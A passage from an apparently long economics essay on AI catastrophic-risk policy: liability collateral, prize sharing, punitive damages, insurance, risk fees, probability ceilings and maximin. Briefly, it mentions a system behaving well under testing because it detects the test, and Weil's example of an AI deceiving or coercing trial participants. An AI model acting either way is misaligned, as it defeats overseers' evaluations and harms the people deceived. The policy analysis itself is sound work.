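If we set these equal, pD still cancels but pC does not. Each state prefers to lead when V is above (I + pC) ÷ (1 − p). The social planner's threshold is (I + 2pD) ÷ (1 − p), so the two thresholds are equal when C is 2D. With D at 10, the investment I at 1 and an 80 per cent chance of success, C is 20, and the preemption threshold rises from 1.25 to 6.25.

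A charge on a polluter normally covers only the harm to other people, which here would be D, because the polluter already suffers its own share. Tan's charge is 2D because a state that expects its rival to deploy also ignores its own loss, so the charge has to cover both losses. If the rival were going to wait, the state would count its own loss and a charge of D would be enough. A charge of 2D would then be too high, and the state would hold back until V reached 8.75.

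Tan says the rule eliminates the suicide region. The rule prevents deployments that leave the two states worse off in total, but a leader may still deploy at a loss to itself. When V is 7, the leader expects −1.4 after the charge but still deploys because following would give it −2.

Tan's formula also doesn't match his text. In the text, developers post collateral in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the formula, the leader loses it only if the AI fails. If forfeiture is certain, C needs to be only 2pD, which is 4 in the example. Collateral of 20 would then raise the threshold to 26.25, more than four times the planner's.

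The trigger also changes what a regulator has to know. If developers pay only on failure, the regulator must estimate D but can leave each developer to judge its own p. If forfeiture is certain, the regulator must estimate both D and p. Tan has a good reason for the earlier trigger, since nobody would be left to pay after extinction. But a certified developer keeps its money whatever risk remains, so the certifier would in effect be setting a ceiling on risk. If certified systems still had a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threshold would be back at 1.25.

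Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral of 2D. If D counted only American lives, at $10 million each, 2D would be $6.8 quadrillion, about 60 times the world's annual output. He treats the rule as a guide to direction, since any collateral raises the threshold. He thinks 2D could be a realistic target for disasters that society would survive.

### Sharing the prize

Tan's other rule gives the follower a share of the prize, S. Setting the preemption threshold, I ÷ ((1 − 2S)(1 − p)), equal to the planner's threshold gives

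S = pD ÷ (I + 2pD)

In the example this is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. The two rules respond very differently to a larger loss:

| D | Liability needed | Follower's share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 40% |
| 100 | 200 | 48.8% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 49.9% |

The liability grows in proportion to D, but the share never reaches half. Tan recommends adjusting the share to the severity of the risk, yet an equal split comes close to the planner's choice at any D. Under an equal split, neither state would hurry to lead, because the leader would pay for the investment and receive no more than the follower. A state whose rival was waiting would deploy once V passed 7.5 if D were 10, or 52.5 if D were 100. Both thresholds are 1.25 above the planner's, which are 6.25 and 51.25.

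Setting the share slightly too low does much more harm. A share of 40 per cent is right when D is 10, but if D is really 100, it leaves the preemption threshold at 6.25 instead of 51.25. A government that doesn't know D should therefore prefer an equal split to a careful estimate of the ideal share.

A promise to share the gains is hard to make credible. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an advance commitment to share extraordinary gains from AI, but the dominant winner he expects could break it. Military power is also harder to divide than money. Even if both sides kept the promise, it would make them account for each other's losses but not the rest of the world's.

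### Damages for near misses

Ordinary liability fails even for disasters far smaller than extinction. A company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had compensated their families, and lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI causes a survivable accident that could have been far worse. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while a court could still order the payment.

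The main example in Weil (2024), *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, is an AI that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. Weil supposes that 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, for a total of $10 million, and that a jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 receives $20 million in punitive damages.

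The general formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives each plaintiff

N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that no court could compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own harm, and CT is the total expected harm that courts could compensate. EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is its average over all compensable harms. EP is 1 if halving the chance of the injury would halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if it would cut that risk by only a tenth. The last term therefore makes awards largest for the accidents that most resemble the feared catastrophe.

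The example charges the developer in full only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. If its chance was 10 per cent, the developer would expect to pay an average of $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The formula corrects for this if CT is the harm expected in advance, which would be $1 million instead of $10 million. The punitive damages would then total $20 billion, and a 10 per cent chance of paying them has an expected cost of $2 billion. However, Weil describes estimating CT as working out how much harm the system has actually done, which would remove the correction. A $20 billion award also brings back the problem of insolvency. In an interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan 2024), Weil puts the largest liability policies now available at around $10 billion.

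A court would still need a value for D. If a developer created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would charge it one millionth of the value assigned to extinction. On the earlier valuations, the charge would be $3.4 billion if only American lives count, $80 billion if everyone alive counts and $100 quadrillion if 10 quadrillion future lives count in full.

US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they hesitate to award large multiples of the actual harm. Weil's example requires a multiple of 200. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change the rules. The economist objects that juries would be guessing at N. Weil answers that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury makes it after seeing how a system failed. He argues that juries would not have to be accurate in each case as long as they did not err systematically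 in one direction.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that such unpredictable awards would make developers more careful, and suggests that developers might spend money on lawyers instead. The discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* raises the more serious possibility that developers would learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits but leave the catastrophic risk much as it was. The EP term reduces the reward for doing this, but only if juries can tell which accidents are related to the catastrophe. Weil accepts that the scheme works poorly if survivable accidents are unlikely to happen before a catastrophe.

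### Insurance and its limits

Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of insolvency by making an insurer's money available as well as the developer's. Most proposals are modeled on the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owner of a reactor site buys $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, owners across the industry pay up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total at $15.5 billion, and a surcharge can take it above $16 billion. Congress decides how to handle any further losses. If each life is valued at $10 million, the whole pool would cover about 1,600 deaths.

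Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making AI developers solely liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a limit and without proof of fault. Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a legal limit above that level, with compulsory insurance, would increase what victims could recover. He expects a limit far above $200 billion to reduce the amount of AI development without making it more careful. Insurance might also restrain the companies that most underestimate a danger, which are the most likely to press ahead, because their premiums would be based on someone else's estimate of the risk.

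Weil opposes copying Price-Anderson because it leaves the public with the largest losses. He argues that this may be tolerable for nuclear power, since regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to make the most capable AI safe. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supports compulsory insurance for losses that private capital can cover and admits that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks. A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too, so the insurer has no reason to charge for it.

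Several proposals would increase the money available to pay damages. Weil would make every leading developer pay a share of any damages that the responsible company couldn't afford, as reactor owners do, and an article in Lawfare would base each company's share on how risky it was. If the developers were together worth $5 trillion, their payments would cover at most 500,000 deaths. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) would have the government pay for losses above the private layers of coverage.

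Tan also suggests catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money that they lose if a defined disaster happens. The developer pays them interest for taking the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates that five laboratories paying about $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover at first. That would compensate for 35 to 50 deaths at $10 million each, although the article predicts that the market will grow.

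After extinction, nobody would be left to receive this money. An investor would lose the same stake whether a disaster killed 1,000 people or everyone, so the interest rate can't reflect the difference. Insurance might still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly. Weil argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring, are largely the same ones that would prevent the worst outcomes.

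### Paying before the harm

Trout's other proposal avoids the problem of collection because developers would pay the government a fee before each large training run. A government agency would estimate the loss from various disasters, and experts, surveyed regularly, would estimate the chance that a system of a given size would cause them. The fee would rise with the risk. This is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity causes to others.

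Developers would also answer the survey, and they would have a reason to understate the danger. Trout proposes paying respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Under certain conditions, people do best under this method by answering honestly if they expect most others to be honest. The agency could also leave out a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

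This might produce honest estimates, but they can still be badly wrong. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list measurement among the difficulties of taxing AI. Weil prefers liability for a similar reason. A carbon tax works because a tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount to climate change whoever emits it, but nobody can directly measure how dangerous an AI system is.

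If D counts American lives, the fee for a run with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe would be $34 trillion. For a developer that could raise $100 billion, the fee would in effect ban any risk above 1 in 34,000.

Legislators have so far shown more interest in audits than in fees. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. Connecticut enacted a law in the spring of 2026 that lets the state approve up to five such bodies on a trial basis. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors, giving the auditors a reason to be lenient, and he wants insurers to do the job instead. Audits don't make developers pay for the remaining risk, and they limit that risk only if the auditors have a standard to enforce.

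### Ceilings on probability

Other dangerous industries have numerical standards for acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives two examples. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's yearly risk of killing any given member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living nearby face from other causes, though this aim is not a legal limit.

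Accidents kill about 6 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the US goal allows an added risk of about 6 in 10 million. For 50,000 people living near a reactor, that means an average of 0.03 deaths a year. If an AI imposed the same risk on all 8 billion people, the average would be 4,800 deaths a year. A limit on each person's risk doesn't depend on how many people would die at once, so a limit borrowed from nuclear power would probably be too loose for the risk of extinction.

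A ceiling on risk can help in a race without any estimate of the loss, D. In Tan's model, safety improves with research. If both states had to wait until the risk fell from 20 to 1 per cent, total research time would nearly triple. With D at 100, the gap between the preemption threshold and the planner's threshold would shrink from 50 to about 2. The loss would still cancel out of each state's decision, but leaving it out would matter much less.

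Choosing the ceiling still implies a range of values for D. Suppose a regulator sets it at 1 in 100,000, and a developer has to spend $9 billion to get there from 1 in 10,000. That works out to $100 trillion per catastrophe averted. Suppose also that a further cut to 1 in a million would cost $90 billion, or $10 quadrillion per catastrophe averted, and the regulator doesn't require it. If the regulator knew the costs and believed the probabilities, its D lies between those two figures. A ceiling lets officials avoid announcing a value for D, and they may never have to agree on one.

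The larger problem is showing that a system meets the ceiling. Even 3 million independent trials without a catastrophe would give just 95 per cent confidence that the risk per trial was below one in a million. Aircraft engineers can't observe a billion flight-hours before certifying a new design either, but they can test the parts and calculate how often they will fail together. AI has no comparable parts, and a system might behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested.

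*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI developers usually rely on capability thresholds instead, which require extra safeguards once a system can do something dangerous. Many also use marginal risk, the increase over a baseline, but they choose different baselines. In a race, the choice of baseline could defeat the purpose of a ceiling. If the baseline is a rival's equally dangerous system, the marginal risk is zero however large D and p are, for much the same reason that D cancels out in Tan's model. Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are expected to define what risk they will accept, but the code doesn't set a numerical ceiling.

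### When nobody knows the probability

An older rule, the safe minimum standard, needs less precise information. The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed it for natural resources in 1952, and Richard Bishop applied it to endangered species in 1978. Under this rule, a government should keep enough of a species alive for it to survive, unless the cost is unacceptably high. For AI, the equivalent would be to forbid systems that might cause extinction unless doing without them would be intolerable. The developer would have to prove that the exception applies, rather than the public having to prove that its survival is worth more than the prize. The exception still sets a limit on how much people should give up.

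Maximin is a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying it everywhere would be absurd, since the worst result of crossing a road is death. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Cass Sunstein argues that it can be reasonable when regulators can't assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding that outcome doesn't require an extreme sacrifice.

Extinction from AI fits the second condition better than any other danger. The first condition is more doubtful because experts do offer probabilities, although these differ by factors of thousands. The rule, like an infinite D, can't be used to choose between options that might all end in extinction. Someone who thinks AI could prevent an extinction-level pandemic would say that a ban on AI might end in extinction too. Sunstein's version works better for choosing between a fast and a careful route to the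 same technology, where the sacrifice is a delay.

### Prices against quantities

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked whether a regulator who is unsure of an industry's costs should set a charge or a limit. Suppose D is $100 trillion, so removing one percentage point of risk is worth $1 trillion. Each point a developer removes costs $0.2 trillion more than the last, and the regulator expects the fifth to cost $1 trillion, so a 5-point cut looks right. The right cut might be 3 points if safety proves harder than expected, or 7 if it proves easier.

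With a charge of $1 trillion a point, the developer makes the right cut in either case, because it stops when another cut would cost more than the charge. A fixed limit produces a 5-point cut and wastes about $0.4 trillion whichever way the regulator was wrong. Weitzman showed that a charge wastes less when the cost of further cuts rises more steeply than their benefit falls, and that a limit wastes less in the opposite case. Uncertainty about D alone is no reason to prefer either, since a regulator who underestimates the loss will set the charge too low or the limit too loose.

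If D is fixed, each percentage point of risk adds the same expected harm, which favours a charge. But the harm may grow faster than the risk, because people would demand disproportionately more compensation as the risk rises, until no payment is enough. A cap is then safer at high risks. A cap is also safer when regulators control speed or computing power instead of risk itself and the danger rises sharply at some point. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a rise can occur when capability passes the safety threshold.

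British nuclear regulation combines the two approaches. Operators may not exceed an upper limit on risk, and below it they must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI regulator could similarly forbid high risks and charge developers for lower ones.

Weitzman's comparison assumes that a company's costs of complying are also costs to society. In a race, much of what a competitor gives up by slowing down goes to its rival. In the two-country game from the first section, the prize V and D are both 100. A country facing a fast rival gains 30 by going fast too, so a charge has to exceed 30 to stop it. That figure depends on the prize and not on D. If the prize turned out to be 200, the charge would have to exceed 60, and a charge of 31 would raise money without stopping the race. A ban on going fast works at either prize if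 inspectors can shut a project down. If the only penalty is a fine, the ban works like a charge, and the fine has to exceed the gain from going fast.
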